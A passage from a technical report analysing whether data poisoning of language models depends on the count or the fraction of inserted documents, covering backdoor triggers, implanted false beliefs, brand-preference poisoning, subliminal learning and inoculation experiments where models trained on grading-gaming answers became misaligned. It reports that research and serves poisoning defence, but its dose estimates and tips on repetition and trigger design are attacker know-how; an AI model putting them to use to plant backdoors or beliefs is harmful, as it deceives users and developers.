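The product ηhT determines whether the displacement x depends on the count or the fraction. When ηhT is small, the bracket is close to ηhT, the curvature h cancels, and x ≈ ηg × εT. If each step trains on one document, εT is the number of exposures, so the displacement depends on the count. When ηhT is large, the exponential is close to zero and x ≈ εg/h. The displacement then depends on the fraction, and training for longer at the same fraction does not increase it.

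In the table, ηg is 0.02 and 250 exposures are spread evenly over the run. With η and h fixed, each value of ηhT corresponds to a corpus size, so the last row represents a corpus a thousand times larger than the first.

| ηhT | Displacement after 250 exposures | Exposures needed for a displacement of 3 | Dose exponent α at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.98 | 151 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 237 | 0.42 |
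| 10 | 0.50 | 1,500 | 1.00 |

The last column gives α, the local exponent with which the required count grows with T. If z = ηhT, then α = 1 − z/(e^z − 1), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases. A comparison of only the smallest and largest corpora would show that a thousandfold increase in data takes ten times as many exposures, which gives an exponent of about 0.33. A measured exponent between 0 and 1 can thus be an average over this transition, and extrapolating it to still larger corpora would underestimate the dose.

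You can also read 1/(ηh) as the number of steps for which the model retains an exposure. In the last row that is a tenth of the run, so only about the last 25 of the 250 exposures still contribute, which gives a displacement of 25 × 0.02 = 0.50. In the first row it is a hundred times the length of the run, so all 250 count almost fully.

The curvature h connects this model to the share rule. Suppose only the opposing documents resist the change, so that h = mk, where k is the average curvature per opposing document. The product ηhT then equals ηk times the number of opposing documents the model has trained on, so unrelated text has no effect on it. After many opposing documents, the displacement settles at (g/k) × N/(mD), which is proportional to the ratio of inserted to opposing documents. With no opposing documents, h is zero and the displacement stays at ηg times the number of exposures,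 however long training lasts.

In a real network, h is unlikely to be exactly zero even for a unique trigger, because the parameters that store the backdoor also serve other purposes. Unrelated text can then erode it slowly. The illustration leaves out much else:

- Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescale each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.
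- The learning rate changes during training, so exposures at different times have different weights.
- The network learns new features, which means that g and h change too.
- The pull g weakens as the model learns the behaviour, whereas here it stays constant.

### How well the approximation holds in language models

The bracket in the formula also appears in research on training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to the final model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) derives it by following an example's effect through all later training steps. Among n training examples, the effect of one on the parameters along a direction with curvature h is about

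(g/n) × (1 − e^(−ηhT)) ÷ h

A single pass over n examples in batches of B takes T = n/B steps. Along flat directions, an example's effect comes to ηg/B, which doesn't depend on n. Along steep directions, it comes to g/(nh), which shrinks as the dataset grows. The derivation assumes that curvature and average gradients are constant within each segment of training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives the same expression with a different curvature matrix, and notes that this approach, unlike older methods, doesn't assume that training has converged.

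In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how long a fixed curvature stays accurate, using a model with 150 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. At every tenth of the run, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation and continued training on that. With batches of 64 sequences, the approximation made at the 90% mark predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for a further 8.4% of the run. Approximations made in the first 60% stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the run. The one-variable model is therefore a reasonable guide to the end of pretraining but a poor one to the beginning, when much of the feature learning happens.

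Measurements by Meterez and colleagues also suggest that a single run contains both regimes. At large batch sizes, they found training at the edge of stability, where a higher learning rate would make the steepest directions diverge. Along those directions, ηh is very roughly 1, once h includes the optimiser's rescaling. Over 100,000 steps, ηhT would be around 100,000 along the steepest directions and below 1 along any that are more than 100,000 times flatter. The curvatures they could resolve spanned six orders of magnitude, which is wide enough to include both. The unit that applies to an inserted behaviour then depends on which directions the behaviour uses.

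### What happens to clean text as the poison rate rises

The theory paper by Halder and colleagues from September 2026 contains a general version of the fraction rule. They consider a model trained on a mixture with a fraction ε of poison and assume a well-determined optimum, meaning that the clean loss rises in every direction away from its minimum. They prove that the poison then moves the best parameters by

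−εH⁻¹g + terms of order ε²

H is the matrix of curvatures, and g is the difference between the poison's gradient and the clean gradient. The formula is the many-parameter form of εg/h, with a minus sign because a gradient points uphill. The loss on clean text is flat at its minimum, so a small shift raises that loss only in proportion to ε².

Their measurements don't match that prediction. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus, and added triggered examples that ended in random characters or in French translations. Perplexity on clean text rose by roughly Cε^a, where the exponent a was generally not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss with a well-determined optimum can't produce a fractional exponent, so some assumption must fail in real pretraining.

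They propose that this happens because training stops before the flattest directions have settled, which is the small-ηhT regime again. They measured curvature in a model with 168 million parameters and found that directions thin out gradually as curvature approaches zero, with no sign of a gap. They also argue that an optimiser like Adam, if its rescaling stays constant over the period, changes how fast each direction settles but not where. By that argument, adaptive optimisers would move the transition between count and fraction without removing it. Applying their solvable equations to real language models requires several assumptions that they state but haven't tested.

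A simplified regression model in the same paper comes closest to the idea of opposing data. Each example informs just one coordinate, and the estimate for a coordinate is a weighted average of the examples that reach it. If only a few clean examples reach each coordinate, a single poisoned one can dominate the estimate, and the poison rate determines how many coordinates are affected. If many clean examples reach each coordinate, the poison shifts every estimate slightly. For one choice of how often extreme examples occur, the clean error grows as ε^0.5 where clean examples are scarce and as ε where they are plentiful, which matches simulations.

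These results don't settle whether count or fraction governs a specific behaviour. For each model, Halder and colleagues varied the fraction within a fixed token budget, so the count rose with it. They did not vary the count at a fixed fraction in separate, complete runs. Their checkpoints show what happens as exposures accumulate at a constant rate, but the learning rate and the model's general ability change over the same period.

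### Predictions for rare and common behaviours

If opposing data decides which unit matters, a rare behaviour that clean text doesn't oppose should take a constant number of documents to teach. Adding unrelated text should barely weaken it, so α should be near 0. A common behaviour that clean text does oppose should depend on its share of the examples in the same context, so α should be near 1 whenever the corpus grows without changing its composition. *Phantom Transfer* fits the second prediction if its clean examples answered the same kinds of prompt as the poisoned ones.

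Corpus size and the amount of opposing text can also change independently. Doubling a corpus by adding computer code should have little effect on a preference between two brands, while a much smaller addition of product reviews could halve the inserted documents' share of the inserted and opposing text. Filtering out opposing text should work as well as adding more inserted documents. In the example with 100 million clean documents, removing 90% of the 100,000 that oppose the behaviour brings the share of 2,500 inserted documents back to 20%. Both predictions assume that clean text is either neutral or opposed, but in some cases it helps the model learn the inserted behaviour.

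The theory suggests that when teaching a model good conduct, the choice of context could matter as much as the number of documents. Stories about AI systems in general compete with everything else people have written about AI. Documents about an assistant with an invented name have almost no competition, so a fixed number might be enough to teach the model how that assistant behaves. The difficulty would then be getting the model to behave the same way when the name is absent.

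## Facts, beliefs and preferences at different doses

The argument from opposing data assumes that unrelated text has no effect. Facts about invented people are a good test of this assumption because no other text contradicts them, so the share rule predicts a constant count. Experiments on factual knowledge partly contradict this prediction, because a model has limited capacity for facts and unrelated text uses some of it.

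### How many exposures a fact needs

Researchers who study factual knowledge usually count exposures per fact. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts (for example, that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles) and generated many differently worded documents about each. They mixed these documents into ordinary web text during pretraining, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that were not in the training data. Accuracy was around chance with no exposures, then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added a similar amount.

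Gaber and colleagues' main finding was that an exposure in one language does little for answers in another. In a model with 360 million parameters that trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in one language helped answers in the other only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the same language as the answers. At that rate, 1,000 Arabic documents helped answers in English about as much as nine English documents. With 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. They also trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens, and found no transfer between them. A count of documents therefore means little unless the model connects those documents with the situation in which they will be used.

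Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model can store. They trained models from scratch only on biographies of invented people, whose birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes they chose at random. Because the attributes were random, the amount of information in them can be calculated exactly. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so each person takes log₂(2 × 10¹⁴), or 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They used each model's prediction errors on names and attributes to calculate how many bits it had learned, then divided that by its number of parameters.

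Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the attributes of about 4 million people after 1,000 exposures, or 2 million after 100. These exposures differ from passes over the corpus, since a single pass over Wikipedia might include a well-known fact a thousand times.

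### When unrelated text takes up the room

Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies to one eighth of the training tokens. The other seven eighths were biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once, so the models learned almost nothing about them. This junk text contradicted none of the useful facts. Yet with the same 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they had without the junk. Even with 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, they stored 3, 1.5 and 1.3 times less, respectively, than with 100 exposures and no junk.

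Two variations made the junk much less harmful. When the junk repeatedly covered the same 1,000 people, it didn't reduce how much the model learned from the useful biographies. When every useful biography began with a special token, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to twofold, and 300 exposures made up for it completely. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page.

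These runs give rough values for the dose exponent. The table is the author's own calculation, using 100 exposures without junk as the fixed effect and counting all the tokens in each run as its corpus.

| Junk text | Exposures needed for the same effect | Corpus, relative to the run without junk | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | 8 times larger | 0 |
| 100 million people, useful text tagged | 300 | 24 times larger | 0.35 |
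| 100 million people, no tag | over 1,000 | over 80 times larger | over 0.5 |

The useful text was of the same kind in all three cases, and no other text contradicted it. The cases differed in how much the model could still learn from the surrounding text and how easily it could distinguish that text from the useful text. Repetitive junk soon stops producing prediction errors, so it stops changing the parameters. Random junk produces errors at every step, and the resulting parameter changes probably overwrite facts that the model has only half learned. In the one-variable illustration, unrelated text gives the curvature h a value well above zero.

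This is close to a worst case, because real web text resembles the inserted facts less than biographies resemble each other, and much of it consists of patterns a model can learn.

### A threshold in the mixing ratio

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into real educational web pages and trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. Recall stayed near zero when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% and about 80% at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps.

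Longer training did not help below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the ratio at 20% and extended the smallest model's training to 512 billion tokens. The model had then seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall was still near zero. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models without any web text, 1,000 exposures were enough for them to reach full capacity.

Lack of space doesn't explain the failure either. If each invented person takes about 48 bits, all 320,000 need about 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could hold 140 million bits. This result is the strongest experimental case for measuring the dose as a fraction. It is also relevant to production models, because the long run used over 7,000 tokens per parameter, even more than the heavily trained 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*.

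Above the threshold, however, the same experiment supports measuring the dose as a count. When the ratio r was over 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given level of recall was proportional to 1/r. Exposures are proportional to steps times r, so the number of exposures needed was constant. At lower ratios, the number of steps rose much faster as r fell. At 25%, training took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted from a power law fitted to the higher ratios.

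### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing how a model uses its capacity to packing a knapsack, where the aim is to fill a limited space with the most valuable items. Suppose a model can store M bits and has trained until its loss is as low as that capacity allows. It can use each bit either for an inserted fact or for some regularity in the web text, and its loss is lowest when each bit goes where it reduces prediction error most.

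If a fact comes up in a fraction f of all the contexts in training, storing one more bit of it reduces the average loss by f. The value of a bit spent on web text depends on how much the model already knows. Suppose the loss on web text follows the usual power law:

web loss = C + A × M^(−b)

Its slope gives the value of one more bit:

A × b × M^(−(b+1))

(Strictly, one multiplies this by the share of web text in the mixture, which is close to 1 if the inserted part is small.) A fact is worth storing only if f exceeds this value. Below that point the best allocation gives the fact no capacity at all, so recall doesn't fall gradually with the ratio. The threshold frequency is

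f ∝ M^(−(b+1))

The formula doesn't include training time or corpus size, so for a given model, the number of exposures needed to reach the threshold is proportional to corpus size (α = 1). A larger model has a lower threshold because it has already learned the most useful regularities in web text and gains less from learning more of them.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different frequencies. For each model size, they looked for the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. That threshold fell as the 1.152 power of model size, reasonably close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the loss on web text. They found a similar pattern in the public model families Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, where larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects. For these models, they had to use Wikipedia page views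 as a stand-in for frequency in the training data.

In experiments that follow the Chinchilla rule, the corpus grows in proportion to the model, so the formula implies that the count at the threshold changes as M × M^(−1.152), or M^(−0.152). Over the 22-fold range of model sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, the count would fall by just under 40%. A threshold that depends strictly on corpus fraction could therefore look almost exactly like a constant count. Souly and colleagues ruled this out for the gibberish backdoor by also training on half-size and double-size corpora, but many experiments on other behaviours have no such check.

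The threshold probably didn't affect the gibberish backdoor because the backdoor's dose was far above it. In the 410-million-parameter experiment, each person accounted for about 0.00003% of all tokens at the ratio that worked. Scaling that figure with the measured exponent gives a threshold of about 2,400 inserted tokens for the smallest model in the 250-document study and 1,500 for the largest. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 260,000 tokens, which is close to the backdoor's dose. This estimate is this report's own extrapolation and applies a result about biographies to a backdoor, so it is good to an order of magnitude at best. It suggests how a document count that works in every published experiment could start to fail at production scale.

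The threshold applies to each fact separately, so a ratio of 30% is less alarming than it sounds. Spread over 320,000 people, it comes to about one token in a million for each. Someone who wants to teach ten facts needs a very small part of the corpus, and someone with too many facts for their budget can do better by dropping some. Gu and colleagues tried this on the 410-million-parameter model:

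| Share of the 1.28 million biographies kept | Recall |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 62.5% | near zero |

Rewriting facts more briefly has the same effect, because each fact then appears more often in the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues continued pretraining a model on real Wikipedia biographies and added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation. This roughly doubled the frequency of each fact and quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Tripling the frequency raised that number 20-fold.

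Similar jumps occurred when the inserted text taught a simple skill, calculating the slope of the line through two points. The capacity argument might therefore cover more than facts, though one arithmetic exercise is weak evidence that it covers dispositions.

### Beliefs that contradict earlier training

It's harder to make a model accept a claim that its earlier training contradicts than to teach it about an invented person, about whom it starts with no information. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic news articles, textbooks, papers and other documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They call a claim deeply believed if the model applies it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much as it does true statements.

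The researchers tested 24 claims, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility. The most plausible were about events after the model's training data ended, which nothing in that data could contradict. Next came false versions of earlier events, then technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

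Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Models typically began to answer in line with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is about 2 to 12 times as many tokens as the gibberish backdoor needed. With 10,000 documents, belief in the false versions of earlier events and the technical falsehoods was already high, as measured by direct questions. Belief in the least plausible claims kept rising up to 40,000 documents.

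How well a claim took hold depended partly on how strongly the earlier training opposed it. Before fine-tuning, the team measured the probability the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted how well each claim took hold, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their tests (1 would be a perfect prediction). The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility were a weaker predictor.

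Opposing data therefore seems to matter even when it comes from an earlier stage of training, but its role differs from the one in the share rule. Fine-tuning used synthetic documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, few of which can have mentioned the claim. The contradicting text had already set the model's initial belief in the claim, but it was not there to counteract the synthetic documents during fine-tuning. A model with a lower initial belief needs more exposures to accept the claim, and that number need not depend on the size of either corpus.

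If Slocum and colleagues mixed synthetic documents and web pages half and half at every dose, belief rose with the document count while the fraction stayed constant. The fraction alone would then not be enough to measure dose. The results wouldn't give a value for α, because the researchers did not vary the number of web pages while keeping the number of synthetic documents fixed. The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents applies to a short fine-tuning run on a finished model. It can't be applied to pretraining, where the model would keep seeing contradicting text between the inserted documents.

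### Distinct documents against repeats

So far a repeated document has counted the same as a new one. Slocum and colleagues tested this by fixing the number of training steps and varying the number of distinct documents. They could cut that number substantially without weakening the model's belief in the more plausible claims, but belief in the least plausible claims did weaken. For one of these, the rate of answers in line with the false claim fell from 80% with 40,000 distinct documents to 50% with 2,000, each seen about 20 times.

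For plausible claims, then, belief depends mostly on the number of exposures. A single pass over 2,000 documents is at the bottom of the range where belief begins to emerge, more because there are too few exposures than because there are too few documents. An attacker or developer who can control repetition needs to write far less text than the headline count suggests. One who relies on a web crawl may need to write more, because developers usually remove duplicate pages.

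Variety does affect how widely a model applies what it has learned. In another test, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At the low end, all the documents were paraphrases of one description. Variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying it indirectly, for instance when estimating a quantity that would change if the claim were true.

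Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, comparing 1,000 passes over one fixed biography per person with 1,000 exposures in constantly changing wording. Models trained on the fixed biographies stored slightly less knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to capacity wasted on memorising sentences. Their earlier work found a much larger difference in how well models could use what they had learned. Models trained on fixed biographies could recite the facts but could hardly ever answer questions about them, even after fine-tuning on similar questions.

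Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison with biographies in ordinary web text. Given only a person's name, their 8-billion-parameter model recovered personal details more accurately after training on many paraphrases than after training on the same number of exact copies. However, models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, still failed to answer the original questions.

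More repetition can even do harm. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on one set of documents for 100 passes. Perplexity fell and then levelled off, but factual recall peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed. This doesn't contradict Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000-pass runs, because they trained from scratch, while this study used adapters on an existing checkpoint. It does show that a dose-response curve measured in repeats may turn downwards, and that perplexity would not reveal it.

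The same researchers found that an entity's frequency best predicted whether the model learned new facts about it. The model learned facts about common entities for a few passes and then forgot them, and it learned little or nothing about rare ones. Existing knowledge thus seems to lower the dose needed to learn a new fact, provided it doesn't contradict that fact.

### Preferences, recounted by tokens

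A preference between two brands should behave differently from an invented fact, because the web already contains opinions about both brands. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues inserted short exchanges that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, and the exchanges made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of those tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the exchanges did so in 52% to 55% of cases.

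Graf and colleagues report the results by percentage. Because their corpora grew with the models, the same percentage means 20 times as many tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. The next table was calculated for this report by multiplying each percentage by 40 tokens per parameter, and its runs are sorted by the result. The last column gives the shift in percentage points before fine-tuning, which removed most of it.

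| Inserted tokens | Parameters | Fraction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 1.0 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 |
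| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 |

The shift closely follows the number of inserted tokens. At a fixed fraction of 0.001%, it grows from 3.0 to 11.2 points as the count grows 20-fold. Runs with similar counts give similar shifts even when the fractions differ tenfold, as with 260,000 tokens in the smallest model and 284,000 in the 709-million-parameter model. The worst mismatch is between 520,000 tokens (+11.2) and 600,000 (+16.0). Each score uses 60 held-out exchanges, 20 for each of three pairs of brands, so a gap of five points is about three exchanges.

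Above roughly 2.6 million tokens, the shift levels off near 20 points. At 0.1%, all five models receive more than that, and they shift by 19 to 21 points. These similar shifts therefore aren't evidence that a constant fraction has a constant effect, and the runs can't distinguish the two units.

By interpolation between the doses, a shift of 11.2 points would take about 400,000, 230,000, 370,000, 290,000 and 520,000 tokens, from the smallest model to the largest. A line through these values on logarithmic axes has a slope of about 0.1. If the shift took a constant fraction of the corpus, the slope would be 1 and the largest model would need about 8 million tokens.

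That slope is α − γ, because the models grew along with their corpora. A capacity threshold of the kind Gu and colleagues describe would also produce a slope near zero, with both exponents close to or above 1. The recount therefore supports a constant count when model and corpus grow together. It doesn't show that 400,000 tokens would still shift the smallest model if its corpus were 20 times larger.

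The inserted text was also very repetitive. Each run drew on only 40 exchanges, averaging 37.5 words or around 50 tokens each, so the whole set was about 2,000 tokens. The lowest dose in the table repeats that set about 13 times and the highest about 26,000 times. The effect may have levelled off partly because the models had nothing more to learn from 40 short texts. With new exchanges instead of repeats, the shift might have been larger or varied differently with dose.

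The test also used the same format as the training text. In the runs in the table, both the inserted exchanges and the test questions were formatted as chats between a user and an assistant. Ordinary web pages rarely compare car makers in that format, so it may have worked a little like a trigger. Graf and colleagues tried two plainer formats, one without labels, and found shifts of 17 to 20 points. But they tested each base model only in the format it had trained on, and only at the 0.1% dose, where the shifts level off. It is unknown whether the preference would show up in an ordinary product review.

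Even if the recount is correct, it doesn't refute the argument from opposing data. Suppose one web page in a million favours Renault over Citroen, and pages average 1,000 tokens. The largest corpus in these experiments would then contain about 52 opposing pages, compared with about 10,000 insertions at the lowest dose. With so few opposing pages, the share rule also implies a constant count. A corpus of 22 trillion tokens would contain 22,000 opposing pages, more than twice the number of insertions, and beyond that size the number of insertions needed for the same effect would have to grow with the corpus.

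## When clean data strengthens what a fixed set of examples teaches

In the experiments so far, clean data either diluted the inserted text or made no difference. Clarke and colleagues found fine-tuning tasks in which a fixed set of poisoned examples teaches a model almost nothing until clean examples are added to the training set. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience that claims diluting a remedy makes it stronger. In such tasks α is negative over part of the range, because the model needs fewer poisoned examples as the amount of clean data grows.

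### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't visibly show it. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued similar lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked them everyday questions, such as their favourite colour.

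After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it contained another name or none. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test with 15,000 poisoned examples.

The team also fixed the size of the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned fraction. The rate of German answers to Michael was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all were. In a second set of runs on newly generated data, the rate was only 36.7% with 30% poisoned, and it peaked with 35% poisoned. The rise and fall is therefore well supported, but the height and position of the peak are not.

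The share of poisoned examples within a context can't explain these results, because every training example with Michael's name was poisoned whether or not the team added clean ones. But none of those examples was an everyday question, so the model had to generalise from lists of numbers to conversation, and the clean lists changed how it did so.

### Longer training and unrelated data

Adding 100,000 examples to 5,000 also makes training 21 times longer. To check whether the extra steps caused the effect, Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took. The model still never answered in German. When they trained on 100,000 different poisoned examples for nearly as many steps, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. They didn't repeat this check for the smaller mixtures.

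Repetition wasn't the cause either. A single pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1 million clean examples gave 84%, while ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples gave 72% to 77%, with the same number of exposures and the same poisoned fraction.

The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. In one comparison, 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists gave 33.6% German answers. Replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data reduced this to 0%. Replacing half of them gave 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers in the instruction data came from. The trigger was also necessary. When the team removed the names from every example, the rate was 0% in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90% with the names included.

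### Personas, misalignment and digits

Subliminal learning is an unusual channel, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the same effect without it. In one experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird species with obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Earlier work had found that such names can make a model write as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed this persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on general questions. Adding 20,000 clean examples, which gave other users bird names still in use, raised this to 71.9%.

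These persona rates are too high because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted as positive and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained scattered archaic phrases, but those phrases also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the contrast between names remains.

The misalignment experiment is closer to what AI developers do. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of unwanted behaviour under an instruction that asks for it, hoping the model won't behave that way without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues used this method with answers that gamed the grading criterion of small, harmless tasks. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant instruction. When all 970 training examples were poisoned,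 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. That rate was 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples were poisoned. Under the ordinary instruction, the misalignment rate stayed at about 4.5%.

Every run in this experiment took the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain the rise. The poisoned count also fell from 970 to 194 as the effect grew, so a curve that only rises with count or with fraction can't fit the results. The team reported the best of five checkpoints for each run, which inflates the rates slightly; a model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4%.

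They then kept the poisoned 20% and changed the source of the other 80%:

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation instruction |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Mathematical word problems | 6.0% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

A small image classifier behaved similarly. The poison was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The team tested whether the patch would make the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. It did so for 9.8% of these digits without clean data, and for 60.5% after training that included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. When the 9,000 extra digits were 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, the rate was 6.2%. The clean digits from 0 to 4 raised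 the rate about sixfold even though, because the number of training steps was fixed, they cut the exposures to each poisoned image from about 38 to about 8.

Without any clean data, the network learned to give the false label to patched digits from 0 to 4, but it also gave that label to 83.5% of those digits when they had no patch. Clean examples removed this error, so the network gave these digits the false label only when they had the patch. The clean examples also extended the patch's effect to new digits.

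### A minimum count that depends on the batch

Clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128 examples, 400 poisoned lists taught Qwen3-8B nothing. With 500, the highest rate of German answers during training averaged 21%, and with 1,500 it averaged 78%.

The figure of 500 is specific to that batch size. At 500 poisoned lists, a batch of 128 contains 0.64 of them on average. Batches of 16, 32 or 64 gave no German answers in any run, although smaller batches meant more training steps. Adding clean data could also lower the rate of German answers at this dose. Two runs with 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones reached highest rates of 10% and 24%, but two runs with 200,000 clean lists reached only 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean ones.

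Poisoning does not always require one poisoned example per batch. In the largest pretraining run of Souly and colleagues, the model learned the backdoor from only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, which is far more text than a batch normally holds. Their documents contained the gibberish explicitly, whereas a list of numbers carries only a weak signal of German, which may explain the difference.

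### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data don't show which of the two goes with the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the trigger the more likely explanation.

Their model splits the trait into a part b_task that the student attributes to the task and a part b_trig that it attributes to the trigger. On each of the n_p poisoned examples the two parts should add up to 1, the full trait. On each of the n_c clean examples there is no trigger, and the trait should be 0. Fine-tuning also tends to keep the student close to its starting point, which the model represents as a penalty on both parts. The student minimises

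n_p × (1 − b_task − b_trig)² + q × n_c × b_task² + a × b_task² + c × b_trig²

The number q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The penalties a and c act like extra examples without the trait, where a of them contain only the task and c of them contain only the trigger. The task shapes most of the prompt and the whole format of the reply, while the trigger is a single name. A small adjustment to how the student handles the task can therefore produce the trait, so a is much smaller than c.

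At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to both parts are zero, which gives

n_p × (1 − b_task − b_trig) = (a + q × n_c) × b_task = c × b_trig

Everyday questions contain the trigger but not the task, so only b_trig affects the answers to them. Solving for it, and calling it L, gives

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Each fraction in the denominator is an obstacle. The term c/n_p is large when there are too few poisoned examples, and c/(a + q × n_c) is large when there is too little contrast. With the values a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, the formula gives:

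| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match q | Poisoned fraction | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 100% | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 4.8% | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.76 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 1 | 5% | 0.24 |
| 5,000 | 95,000 | 1 | 5% | 0.76 |

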